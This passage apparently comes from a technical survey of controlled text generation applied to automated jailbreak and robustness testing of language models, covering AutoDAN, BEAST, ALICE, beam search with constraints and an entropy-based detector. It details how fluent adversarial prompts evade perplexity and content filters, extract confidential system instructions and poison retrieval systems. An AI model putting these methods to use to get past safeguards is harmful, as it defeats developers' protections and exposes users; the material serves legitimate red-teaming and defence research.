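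Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, came closest to this with other tools. They fine-tuned a dialogue model to take an unsafe reply and write a message that might have led to it. They controlled the message's subject by putting a category name after the reply, partly because this doesn't slow generation. They also adjusted the next-token probabilities to make the messages more effective and less toxic. This raised the average rate of unsafe replies from 63% to 72%, but it also raised the messages' perplexity from 26 to 43. Two automatic classifiers judged the replies, and their verdicts were right in 86% of 100 manually checked examples. The paper cites PPLM only as a way to make a chatbot's own replies less toxic.

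### Suitability for prompt search

PPLM has several advantages for a tester. It outputs ordinary tokens, so nothing is lost in a final conversion to tokens. It samples, and its passages were about as varied as plain GPT-2's. A tester with a new goal needs only a new attribute model, and can combine several models by adding their log-probabilities, although control gets worse. In the comparison by Lorandi and Belz, PPLM's sentiment accuracy fell from 73% to 60% when it also had to control the topic.

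Access is the main obstacle, because PPLM needs the generator's weights and a score that it can differentiate with respect to the generator's activations. PPLM's own discriminators provide such a score because they take those activations as input, but a victim model is a separate network that takes tokens. A tester with white-box access to the railway assistant could pass it the generator's blend of possible next tokens if both models use the same vocabulary. Otherwise, the same token ID could represent "train" in one model and a comma in the other.

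The tester could instead train a small attribute model to predict, from the generator's activations, which prompts will make the assistant write verse. The search would then optimise that prediction, and the tester would still have to try every prompt on the assistant. REINFORCE avoids both problems because it needs only the assistant's response to finished text. Dathathri and colleagues decided against using it for PPLM because it would slow convergence.

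The method is slow. Generating a thirty-token prompt with ten updates per token takes 300 backward passes through the generator, plus another 300 through the victim model if the score comes from that model.

PPLM also looks only one token ahead and can't change tokens it has already generated. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, point out that it can't guarantee that a particular word will appear. If the generator opens with "Tell me about", it may have ruled out the start that a request for rhyming couplets needed. Later updates can change how the generator uses those words, but the victim will still receive them.

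## Reweighting the next token with a discriminator

PPLM changes a generator's activations to shift its next-token probabilities. Another approach takes less compute because it changes the probabilities directly. For each candidate token, a program multiplies the generator's probability by a discriminator's estimate of how likely the text is to end up with the wanted property. Methods in this family differ mainly in how they obtain the discriminator.

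### Bayes' rule for a single token

Let s be the text so far, t a candidate for the next token, and a the wanted property. Bayes' rule gives

p(t | s, a) = p(t | s) × p(a | s + t) / p(a | s)

The divisor is the chance that the text so far will end up with the property. It is the same for every t, so a program can ignore it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p(t | s, a) ∝ p(t | s) × p(a | s + t)

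The generator continues the earlier fragment "Describe the 9:15 to York in" with "detail" 90% of the time and "couplets" 10% of the time. The railway assistant answers in verse 2% of the time after "detail" and 90% after "couplets". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for "detail" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "couplets", which rescale to probabilities of 17% and 83%.

With a perfect discriminator, reweighting one token at a time gives the same distribution as reweighting whole texts. If we multiply the exact rule over all the tokens of a text, each step's divisor cancels the discriminator's value from the step before, leaving p(x) × p(a | x) / p(a), the formula for whole texts. The terms stop cancelling if a method raises the discriminator's value to a power w to get stronger control. Yang and Klein (2021) mention in *FUDGE* that their method could easily use such a weight,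 but they leave it out because it departs from Bayes' rule.

### Training a discriminator on unfinished text

The rule requires a forecast, from the unfinished text s + t, of whether the finished text will have the property. A classifier trained only on complete prompts may be inaccurate on a fragment such as "Describe the 9:15 to York in", and even a sensible judgement of the fragment itself would not be that forecast.

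FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) learns to forecast success by training a classifier on partial texts. Yang and Klein cut each training text after every token and give each prefix the label of the whole text. If "Describe the 9:15 to York in rhyming couplets" produced verse, then "Describe", "Describe the" and every longer prefix are also labeled successes. The prefix ending in "York in" will also appear in prompts that failed. The classifier does best by predicting the share of a prefix's appearances that ended in success. This share is the average over continuations, which would take far too long to compute during generation.

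The share is accurate only if the training texts continue as the generator would continue them. Yang and Klein therefore trained on 10 million samples from GPT-2, their generator, for the poetry experiment.

In that experiment, each method was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Plain GPT-2 and PPLM never succeeded, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time, and their average perplexity was 334, compared with 71 for FUDGE's, so neither the checker nor perplexity measures the quality of verse well.

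One of FUDGE's lines shows the benefit of forecasting. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have been a reasonable next word, but it would have landed on the eighth. FUDGE generated "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

The training samples contained almost no correct couplets, so Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which is common enough to learn, and added their log-probabilities. A tester looking for a rare failure also has few positive examples, but "the assistant breaks its instructions" is harder to split into such parts.

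FUDGE needs the generator's output probabilities but not its weights, and its predictors must use the same tokeniser as the generator. To save time, it scores only the generator's 200 most likely tokens at each step. It can't guarantee the property, partly because a token needed to produce it may not be among those 200.

### Comparing two language models

An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token. GeDi avoids this by using a language model as the classifier. Krause and colleagues train a small model to write text of either of two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, depending on a code at the start. Two runs, one per code, give the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both classes. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into the probability of a class:

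p(positive | text) = p(text | positive) / ( p(text | positive) + p(text | negative) )

Suppose "delightful" has a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a text under the positive code and 0.002 under the negative code. A text that begins with "delightful" is then 91% likely to be positive. If "cinematic" has a probability of 0.05 under both codes, its score is 50%, so it gets no advantage over other neutral words. A model trained on film reviews tends to produce "cinematic" whatever the subject, and comparing the two codes removes this bias.

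Krause and colleagues saw the effect when they used the openings of book chapters as prompts. The small model tended to write film reviews when it generated the continuations itself, but when it only guided a larger GPT-2, the text still read like a book and had the intended tone. Guidance raised the generation time only from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token.

GeDi's estimate is also a forecast in principle, because its training labels describe whole reviews. But it forecasts how a review would turn out, and the generator's text may turn out differently. Besides using a weight above 1, Krause and colleagues scale the log-probabilities by the length of the text so far and discard tokens that score badly, none of which Bayes' rule calls for.

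Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models, an expert trained on text with the wanted property and an anti-expert trained on text without it. The generator's probability is multiplied by the ratio of theirs:

new probability ∝ p(t | s) × ( p_expert(t | s) / p_anti-expert(t | s) )^α

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which the token t changes the odds that the text has the property. DExperts therefore works with odds where GeDi works with probabilities, so the two methods diverge on tokens strongly associated with the property. At the start of a text, GeDi would give similar scores to a word that is 10 times more likely in positive text than in negative text (0.91) and one that is 100 times more likely (0.99). With α at 1, DExperts would multiply the first word's probability by 10 and the second's by 100. A bizarre word with an extreme ratio could be chosen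 as a result, so Liu and colleagues first discard every token to which the generator assigns a low probability.

The test used 10,000 harmless openings, with 25 continuations for each. Unguided GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the openings, compared with 22% for GeDi and 13% for DExperts. Perplexity was 25 for unguided GPT-2, 60 for GeDi and 32 for DExperts. About 650 training comments were enough for DExperts to match GeDi. DExperts also worked on a GPT-3 model whose interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

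In an independent comparison, Lorandi and Belz re-ran GeDi and DExperts and found that GeDi's text had the right sentiment 91% of the time. DExperts scored 50.5% on a set of neutral openings for which its developers had reported 95.4%. Half of the texts were supposed to be positive and half negative, so a generator with no guidance would also score about 50%. DExperts' low score could come from a fault in the re-run as easily as from a weak method.

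To use either method for robustness testing, a tester would need examples of prompts that made the victim fail and prompts that didn't. With a few hundred prompts that got verse out of the railway assistant, the tester could train an expert, which would probably suggest more prompts of the same kinds. The expert would be less useful for finding new kinds of failure.

### The victim model as discriminator

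AutoDAN, the 2023 attack by Zhu and colleagues, needs no such examples because it uses the victim model as the discriminator. The wanted property is that the victim begins with the target response, and the victim's own probabilities show how likely that is. The same model also supplies the next-token probabilities, so generator and victim are one. If s is the adversarial text so far, each candidate token t gets the score

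score(t) = log p(t | request + s) + w × log p(target response | request + s + t)

The discriminator's value means something different here than in GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, since the victim judges the fragment as it stands.

(A group led by Xiaogeng Liu published a different attack called AutoDAN in the same year. It is a genetic method, which starts from prompts that people have written and improves them by recombination and mutation. *CRaFT* (2026) uses the genetic method for comparison and calls it simply "AutoDAN", so a reader who meets the name in a table of results should check which one it means.)

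Scoring every token exactly would take one run of the victim model per token in the vocabulary. FUDGE reduces the work by keeping only the tokens that are most probable under the generator. AutoDAN also keeps a shortlist, but chooses it using both parts of the score. It starts with a random token in the new position and computes the gradient of the target response's log-probability with respect to that token's one-hot vector. As in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), this gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would raise that log-probability. AutoDAN weights these estimates, adds them to the next-token log-probabilities, and keeps the tokens with the highest totals.

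AutoDAN then runs the victim on every token in the shortlist to get its exact score, and draws one at random, favoring higher scores, so different runs produce different prompts. Because the gradient only estimates scores around the current token, AutoDAN repeats the process from the newly drawn one. When the same token has had the highest exact score twice, it adds the latest draw to the prompt and moves on to the next position. This takes about four rounds per token.

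The next-token probabilities must help determine the shortlist. A shortlist chosen by gradient alone often contains no readable tokens, so the exact scoring can only choose among unreadable ones. This helps explain why GCG did so poorly with a perplexity penalty. The version that Zhu and colleagues tested applied the penalty only during exact scoring, after the gradient had chosen the shortlist. When they removed the next-token probabilities from AutoDAN's shortlist step, the perplexity of its prompts rose above 100. When they removed the target response from either stage, the success rate fell almost to zero.

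Each round of AutoDAN takes about as much compute as a round of GCG, namely one gradient computation and several hundred runs of the victim model. Prompts usually reached their highest success rate within 50 tokens, or about 200 rounds, which comes to roughly 100,000 runs for a single request. The compute also grows in proportion to the number of requests that one prompt has to work for.

### Scoring an unfinished prompt

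AutoDAN scores a candidate token by placing the markers that end the user's turn directly after it and measuring the probability the victim model assigns to the target response. This works on unfinished prompts because a chatbot treats the fragment as a complete message and will answer it even if it breaks off mid-sentence. AutoDAN therefore doesn't need to train a predictor on unfinished text or guess how the prompt will continue.

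However, AutoDAN's score ignores how the prompt might continue after the candidate token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the generator has written "Describe the 9:15 to York in" and the candidates are "detail" and "a". The assistant gives the target response a probability of 2% after "in detail" and the same after "in a", because nothing in that fragment suggests verse. But the generator would continue "in a" with "limerick" 20% of the time, which raises the probability of the target response to 90%, and with "nutshell" 80% of the time, which raises it to 5%. The average is 22%. An accurate discriminator of FUDGE's kind would therefore favor "a" by eleven to one, while AutoDAN's score is the same for both candidates, so the choice depends on the next-token probabilities.

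The same thing happens when the victim is a classifier. A sentiment model will label half a review, but it may label "I expected to hate this film" as negative when the full sentence is "I expected to hate this film, but I loved it."

Choosing each token for its immediate effect is most limiting when a phrase works only once it is complete, and least limiting when each extra word helps a little. AutoDAN also can't return to an earlier position. Beam search reduces the risk of missing such phrases by keeping several unfinished prompts at once, so it can keep a prompt ending in "in a" long enough to add "limerick".

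Scoring fragments as if they were finished is useful in practice because every intermediate prompt is one that a tester could send, and its score describes what the victim would do with it. Zhu and colleagues ran each search to a fixed limit, then kept whichever intermediate prompt had worked on the most training requests. Such a prompt may stop mid-sentence. The next-token probabilities don't discourage this, because they measure how well each word follows the last, not whether the text is complete.

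### Why the sum keeps text readable

Some positions in a sentence leave a writer far more choice than others. Entropy measures this choice as the average of −log p over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities p. It is high when many tokens are about equally likely.

Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The entropy is 1.39, close to the maximum for four options. If the victim's part of the score adds one unit to the last token's log-probability, the token's weight is multiplied by *e* (about 2.72) and rises from 0.24 to 0.65, the highest of the four. After rescaling, a sampler would choose it 46% of the time. The text remains readable because all four tokens were natural there.

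If the probabilities are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.17. The same bonus raises the last token's probability from 0.01 to 0.027, but the first token remains the most likely. The last token would need a bonus of about 4.6 to overtake it, whereas 0.08 was enough in the first case.

The sum therefore lets the attack influence the next token mainly where several tokens are plausible. Zhu and colleagues describe this as automatic adaptation to entropy. GeDi and DExperts have the same property because they also add a term to each token's log-probability.

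The protection depends on the size of the bonus, which the formula doesn't limit. A large enough w will push the wrong token into the middle of a word. In the experiments, very small weights produced prompts that rarely worked, and very large ones produced unreadable prompts. The range of usable weights in between was fairly wide for victims that were easy to attack. Victims that are harder to attack need a heavier weight, so the prompts that work on them should be harder to read.

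### The experiments of 2023

Zhu and colleagues trained each adversarial text on 25 harmful requests from a set collected by Zou and colleagues, and tested it on the next 25. They put a perplexity filter in front of the victim model and set its threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts they had collected. The table gives success rates on the 25 test requests with the filter in place, averaged over five runs except where the request was sent without adversarial text.

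| Victim | Request alone | GCG | GCG with perplexity penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 0% | 21.1% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 0% | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 0% | 78.7% | 95.5% |

The Vicuna results are the most informative, because Pythia complied with 84% of the requests without any attack, which left AutoDAN little room to improve. Penalised GCG did worse on Pythia than no attack. On Vicuna, GCG beat AutoDAN by 96.4% to 88.0% without the filter, so AutoDAN's advantage there came from getting past the filter.

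On Vicuna, AutoDAN's text had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary prompts was 126. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the perplexity filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. The comparison somewhat favors AutoDAN, because the filter scored the added text with the request as context, which makes text easier to predict, and because the model that computed the perplexities, Vicuna-13B, is closely related to the one that wrote the text. With Guanaco and Pythia as the generators, the average perplexities were 42 and 63, still well below the median for ordinary prompts.

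Readable prompts also transferred better to new requests and new models. When Zhu and colleagues trained on a single request, AutoDAN worked on 77.6% of the test requests on Vicuna without a filter, against 44.0% for GCG. They also sent prompts found on Vicuna-7B to two OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, which filters both prompts and replies. AutoDAN's prompts got GPT-3.5 to comply 66.1% of the time and GPT-4 29.4% of the time, against 16.7% and 0% for GCG's. Counting only attacks whose replies also got past Microsoft's filter, the rates were 58.9% and 28.9% for AutoDAN and 12.8% and 0% for GCG. The test put GCG at a disadvantage because its prompts came from one model, while Zou and colleagues had used several together to find prompts that transfer. Microsoft's filter for harmful prompts stopped about 21% of AutoDAN's prompts and about 10% of GCG's.

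The success rates are probably too high, because most of them count any reply that doesn't open with a known refusal phrase as a success. Zhu and colleagues checked this method against human labels for 600 replies to AutoDAN's prompts. It gave success rates of 97.0% for Vicuna, 73.0% for GPT-3.5 and 23.5% for GPT-4, while the human labels gave 85.8%, 56.8% and 10.5%. Relative to the true rate, the error was largest for GPT-4, the most capable of the three, whose replies sometimes began as if to comply and then turned to something harmless. The section on judging results discusses the different rates that other papers report for AutoDAN.

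Zhu and colleagues also searched for a prompt that would make a chatbot reveal its confidential instructions, using the first 16 tokens of those instructions as the target response. They trained on 25 sets of instructions and tested on 25 others. The prompts succeeded 95.6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 2% for simply asking. Controllable generation is meant to be flexible, and adapting the search to this task required only changing the target and removing the harmful request.

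Readable prompts also let a developer see how they work. Many of AutoDAN's prompts resembled jailbreaks written by people, although the search had no examples to copy. Some moved the request into a setting that the victim's safety training had probably not covered. Others gave such detailed instructions that following them competed with refusing. A developer can act on either observation, but it is hard to act on a string of word fragments.

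Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 remained difficult. With the weight that had worked on the other models, AutoDAN succeeded on 11.3% of test requests, about the same as GCG's 11.7%. A heavier weight raised AutoDAN's success rate to 35.0% but also raised the text's perplexity from 225 to 769, consistent with the entropy argument. Training on several requests unexpectedly gave worse results than training on one, and Zhu and colleagues suspected a problem in their code. They add that genetic methods, including another one called AutoDAN, could break Llama 2 with readable prompts if a person supplied some working prompts to start from.

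### Detection by entropy

Entropy may also help detect these prompts. If an attack makes most of its progress where many next tokens are plausible, its text may contain unusually many such positions. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for them.

The detector records the entropy of the chatbot's next-token probabilities as the chatbot reads the developer's fixed instructions, and uses the median as a baseline. As the chatbot reads the user's message, the detector keeps a running total of how far each token's entropy is above or below the baseline, resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. A single high-entropy position adds little to the total, but a long run of them pushes it over a threshold and raises an alarm.

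For each of six open chatbots, the test used 1,012 adversarial prompts from five attacks, including 200 from Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN and 200 from the genetic method. It also used 1,012 ordinary prompts, chosen to match the perplexities of three of the more fluent attacks, which made perplexity a poor way to tell the two groups apart. On Llama-2-7B, an adversarial prompt had a higher perplexity than an ordinary one only 46% of the time, slightly below chance. The entropy detector ranked such pairs correctly 88% of the time. Nearly 80% of its alarms came inside the adversarial part of the prompt, compared with 17% to 46% for filters that score perplexity in short windows.

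These figures combine all five attacks, so they don't show how well the detector works on AutoDAN alone. The newest chatbots in the test were from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024, and the experiment measured detection, not how often the attacks succeeded. AutoDAN's success rates from 2023 are evidence about Vicuna, Guanaco and other models of that time, so a tester would have to measure them again on a current model.

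## Beam search with constraints and scores

Beam search keeps a set of several unfinished texts, called the beam, whereas AutoDAN builds a single prompt and can't remove a token once it has added it. In each round, a program extends every text in the beam by one token in several ways, scores the results, and keeps the best few. At first the score was the probability of the text. Researchers later required the text to contain certain words, then added scores from other models, and by 2022 one group was using a score that favored text a classifier would misjudge.

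### How beam search works

*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) places beam search between greedy decoding and scoring every possible text. Greedy decoding can produce a poor text because the best next token may not belong to the best text. Scoring every possible text would avoid this but take far too long. Beam search tries to discard bad options early while keeping those that look weak now but would turn out best.

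The cost is easy to work out. Suppose that the beam holds three texts, the program tries three continuations of each, and the finished text will have four tokens. The program starts with three first tokens. Each of the remaining three rounds then produces 3 × 3 = 9 candidates, so the search needs 27 scorings after the first token. In general,

scorings = (length − 1) × beam size × continuations per text

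A text of twenty tokens would need 171 scorings, although three choices at each of twenty positions allow about 3.5 billion texts.

A beam of 1 can easily miss the best text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester scores each prompt by the probability that the railway assistant will begin its reply with the target response. As a first word, "Recite" scores 0.5 and "Imagine" scores 0.4. A beam of 1 keeps "Recite", but the best prompt the search can build from it scores only 0.55. It drops "Imagine", which would have led to "Imagine the 9:15 to York as a limerick" and a score of 0.9. A beam of 2 keeps both words after the first round, but "Imagine" can still drop out in the next round if two continuations of "Recite" score higher than every continuation of "Imagine". Beams often fill up with near-copies of one text this way.

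*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) measured the effect of beam size on attacks against text classifiers. The method swaps synonyms into a sentence, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the best few versions after each swap. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, the success rate rose gradually as the beam widened from 1. The full method succeeded on 97.9% of reviews and changed 9.7% of the words, while TextFooler, a greedy attack, succeeded on 90.5% and changed 20.9%. BeamAttack also drew its synonyms from more sources, so the beam explains only part of the difference. On the same reviews, BeamAttack queried the classifier an average of 650 times, compared with 114 for TextFooler and 5,125 for a more elaborate search.

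### Requiring particular words

A tester may want only prompts that contain certain words, such as "York" and "limerick". Ordinary beam search may never produce "limerick", because texts without it are more probable at every step.

One solution from 2017 keeps a separate beam for every combination of required words a text might have used so far. The number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so ten required words need 1,024 beams. Hokamp and Liu's grid beam search instead groups texts by how many required tokens they have used, with one beam for each count. Ten single-token words then need eleven beams, for counts of zero through ten.

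A text can enter the beam for two required tokens if it already had two and then added an ordinary token, or if it had one and then started another required word. It may also have been partway through a required phrase, in which case the only token it can add is the next one in that phrase. The search returns the most probable finished text from the beam for texts that contain everything required. It compares texts only with others that have used the same number of required tokens, so a text containing "limerick" doesn't have to be more probable than the more ordinary ones that contain no required words.

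Hokamp and Liu tested this on machine translation by simulating a person who supplies up to three missing words in each round of corrections. For English to German, three rounds raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 18.4 to 43.9. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the required words came from the reference.

Grid beam search still needs more computation as the number of required words grows. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, avoid this by grouping partial outputs by how many required words they already contain and dividing a single beam of fixed size among the groups. Each group then gets fewer places, which can make the text worse.

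*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) shows that counting required words also introduces a bias. A text that has used the common word "train" competes with one that has used the rare word "limerick", and usually ranks higher because it is more probable. The search therefore places the rare word late in the text, even when using it early would have produced a better text.

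Papay and Klinger correct this by subtracting an estimate of how much the remaining words will lower the log-probability, based on how probable each word usually is. In an invented example, the text with "train" has a log-probability of −4 and still needs "limerick", which usually lowers it by 9. The text with "limerick" has a log-probability of −8 and still needs "train", which usually lowers it by 4. Grid beam search ranks the text with "train" higher, because −4 is higher than −8. The corrected scores are −13 for the text with "train" and −12 for the text with "limerick", so the corrected search ranks the text with "limerick" higher. In their experiments, the corrected search found more probable texts overall.

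The correction is a simple prediction of how an unfinished text will turn out. FUDGE needed a trained classifier to make this kind of prediction, but the correction relies on a list of the words that are still missing. A tester looking for a new kind of failure has no such list, so they can't use the correction.

### From required words to scores

Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, allow conditions that combine "and", "or" and "not". A tester could ask for prompts that contain "York", contain either "limerick" or "sonnet", and don't contain "poem". Each of these three conditions is a clause. The goal is the most probable text that satisfies every clause, but Lu and colleagues replace this strict requirement with a penalty:

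maximise p(text) − λ × (number of unmet clauses)

A large λ makes each unmet clause expensive. Ranking all candidates by this total would bring back the bias towards easy words, so NeuroLogic decoding fills the beam in three steps:

1. It drops candidates that have broken a clause beyond repair, for example by using "poem". It also drops those with a low probability or few clauses met.
2. It groups the remaining candidates by which clauses they have permanently satisfied. A text that has used "York" and one that has used "sonnet" go into different groups.
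3. It takes the best candidate from each group in turn until the beam is full. Within a group, a text gets partial credit for a phrase it has begun. If the required phrase is "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", it gets half the credit.

NeuroLogic runs the language model no more often than ordinary beam search does, however many clauses the constraint has. Lu and colleagues tested it on CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write a sentence using a given set of everyday words. GPT-2 with no training for the task used 8.3% of the required words with ordinary beam search and 96.0% with NeuroLogic. After training on the task, it used 82.2% with ordinary beam search, so changing the search raised the share of required words more than training the model did.

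The penalty can come from another model as well as from a count of words. *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses a discriminator's score to re-rank the beam at every step. The method is meant to write better summaries, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title.

Grid beam search can guarantee that its constraints are met because a required word stays in the text once the program has added it. The program can therefore count the required words in each text and reserve places for texts that are further along. This guarantee is lost when the condition is a classifier's score, which can rise with one word and fall with the next. A text that meets the condition at one step may fail it at the next, and the search may finish without meeting it.

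### ALICE and the toxicity classifiers

Hartvigsen and colleagues used this kind of scoring adversarially in ALICE, which adds a toxicity classifier's score to beam search. They built it for ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. They created the dataset to try to correct toxicity classifiers, which often flagged harmless sentences for mentioning a minority group and missed hostile ones that contained no swearwords or slurs.

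GPT-3 wrote all the statements by continuing lists of example sentences. Ordinary sampling produced 260,012 of them and ALICE produced 14,174, or about 5%. ALICE gives each candidate token t the score

score(t) = 0.5 × log p(t | text so far) + 0.5 × log p(chosen label | text so far + t)

ALICE uses a probability from the language model and a classifier's probability for a chosen label. The label is the opposite of what the examples would lead GPT-3 to write, so ALICE favors sentences the classifier calls toxic when the examples are benign, and sentences it calls benign when the examples are toxic.

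The same method would work on film reviews. A tester could give the generator five enthusiastic reviews and search for another that a sentiment classifier labels negative.

Equal weights correspond to a weight of 1 in the shared formula. With beam search, however, a program can no longer ignore the divisor in Bayes' rule for a single token, because the candidates in a beam extend different texts. If the program adds up the token scores, as beam search normally does, the total also includes the classifier's scores for all the earlier fragments. A review that seems negative from the first word would then rank above one that seems negative only at the end, even if the classifier gave both finished reviews the same score.

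Human raters supplied the true labels for two comparisons between ALICE and ordinary sampling. The smaller comparison used the same 125 prompts for both methods. The larger used 8,960 statements drawn at random, so the prompts differed between methods. The table shows how often each method's text fooled HateBERT, the classifier that guided the search.

| Statements | ALICE | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
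| Same 125 prompts | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Larger sample, toxic statements | 59.0% | 26.9% |
| Larger sample, benign statements | 15.5% | 11.4% |

In the smaller comparison, the difference is 33 sentences versus 21. The larger comparison shows a much bigger effect, but nearly all of it is on toxic statements that the classifier missed.

When ALICE pushed towards the label "benign", the text often became benign. Raters judged 40.3% of ALICE's statements from toxic examples to be toxic, compared with 67.7% for ordinary sampling with the same prompts. When the text became benign, the classifier's low score was correct, so the search had changed the meaning without exposing an error. In the larger sample, ALICE's statements were toxic more often than those from ordinary sampling (66.9% compared with 57.9%), so the result probably depends on the prompts.

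ALICE's text was harder to classify mainly for HateBERT, the classifier that had guided it. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the probability that a classifier scores a toxic statement higher than a benign one, which would be 0.5 with random guessing. For HateBERT, this probability was 0.72 on ordinary samples and 0.44 on ALICE's text. For a second classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, it was 0.65 and 0.59. A tester who uses one classifier to guide the search can therefore expect weaker results against others.

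ALICE's text was also more predictable, with an average GPT-2 perplexity of 23.5, compared with 105.3 for ordinary samples. Both averages exclude sentences with a perplexity above 500. Some of this difference would appear without any classifier, because beam search, unlike sampling, selects for high-probability text.

Further training on ALICE's text and ordinary samples together improved two classifiers on three sets of statements written by people. On the same measure, HateBERT gained 7 to 19 percentage points and ToxDectRoBERTa gained 5 to 9. To separate the effects of the two sources, Hartvigsen and colleagues also trained the classifiers on equal amounts of each source alone. For HateBERT, ALICE's text was better than ordinary samples on one of the three sets and worse on two. For ToxDectRoBERTa, it was better on all three by 1 to 3 points. The generated data clearly helped, but there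 is little evidence that the adversarial search was responsible for much of the gain.

### BEAST and fluency from sampling

BEAST, the 2024 attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, extends each prompt in the beam with several next tokens sampled from the victim model's own probabilities, which keeps the prompts fluent. It then ranks all the resulting prompts by an adversarial score alone, such as the probability of the target response, so it needs no fluency penalty or penalty weight.

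However, once a token is in the sample, its probability no longer matters. In the earlier example, "laboratory" follows "The train was" with a probability of only 0.001, and the other two options are "late" and "full". BEAST never draws the same token twice for a given text. If it draws two tokens, "laboratory" is one of them about 0.3% of the time, but if it draws three, "laboratory" is always included, and the search ranks it first whenever it has the best adversarial score.

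The number of draws therefore serves the same purpose as the weight in other methods. Sadasivan and colleagues found that raising it along with the beam size made the attack more successful but slower, and made the prompts less readable. They always set the two numbers equal, so their results can't separate the effect of a wider beam from that of more draws.

BEAST is fast because it runs the victim model forward without computing gradients. Sadasivan and colleagues gave each attack a fixed amount of time on one graphics processor and tested BEAST on 100 harmful requests. The table gives success rates for four of their seven victim models. The other three complied with at least 93% of the requests without any attack, so they are of little use for judging the attacks.

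| Victim | Request alone | BEAST, 1 minute | Best other attack, 1 minute | BEAST, 2 minutes | Best other attack, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 46% | 96% | 56% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 44% | 93% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 68% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 2% | 12% | 6% |

The short time limit favors BEAST. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN (the token-by-token attack by Zhu and colleagues) normally takes more than an hour per prompt, so a one-minute test is a poor measure of what it can eventually find. On Mistral, BEAST's lead shrank from 15 points to 5 when the limit doubled. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded 66% of the time within 10 seconds and, with a larger beam and more draws, 98% within 2.65 minutes. The extra time, larger beam and additional draws didn't help much with Llama 2, a limitation Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge.

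A prompt counted as successful if at least one of five replies contained no refusal phrase. On 50 of the prompts for Vicuna-7B, human raters found a success rate of 96%, close to the 98% found by this automatic check.

An independent test of BEAST found much lower success rates. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) ran it against ten models and found an average success rate of 10%, with 32% on Vicuna-13B and 3% on Llama-2-7B. They used different requests, gave every model a system prompt that emphasised safety, and used a trained model to judge the replies. They also gave BEAST more computation than its original one-minute limit allowed, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the lower rates.

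Boreiko and colleagues then added a filter that flags text containing too many rare token pairs, and adapted each attack to it. BEAST's average success rate stayed at 10%, which suggests that its sampling already produced few rare pairs. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) fell from 28% to 24% but remained well ahead.

BEAST can also search for failures without being given a target response. Sadasivan and colleagues used it to find added text that made the victim model less certain of its answers to factual questions. Human raters judged 52% of Vicuna-7B's answers wrong with the added text, up from 37%, and 53% of Llama-2-7B's, up from 41%. Llama 2 was therefore vulnerable to added text even though it had resisted nearly all the harmful requests. The baseline was the question alone, so adding any irrelevant text might have caused part of the increase.

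BEAST remains in use for testing. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, includes it among its standard attacks.

### Adding scores from several models

Some tests involve more than one model. Suppose the railway assistant searches an archive of help pages, using one model to measure how closely each page matches a question and another to write an answer from the pages it finds. To test whether a single odd page could make the assistant answer in verse, a tester needs a page that the search system will select and that will also affect the answer.

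These models usually have different tokenisers, so a program has to convert the first model's tokens to text and tokenise that text again for the second. Neither step is differentiable, so gradient-based methods can't pass gradients through them.

Beam search avoids the problem because it only needs to compare scores. In *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026), a language model proposes the next tokens, several scoring models rate each candidate text, and the method computes a weighted sum of their scores. Each scoring model receives ordinary text, so it can use its own tokenizer. To add a new goal, a tester needs only another program that takes a text and returns a number.

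One score always measures readability, because Zhang and her co-authors found that low perplexity alone could leave text that another model easily recognised as unnatural. They ask a language model whether the text is readable and compare its logits for "yes" and "no". This gives a graded score, which guides the search better than a yes-or-no answer because it can distinguish between two unreadable drafts. They also cap the score, so text that is already readable enough gains nothing from becoming more readable.

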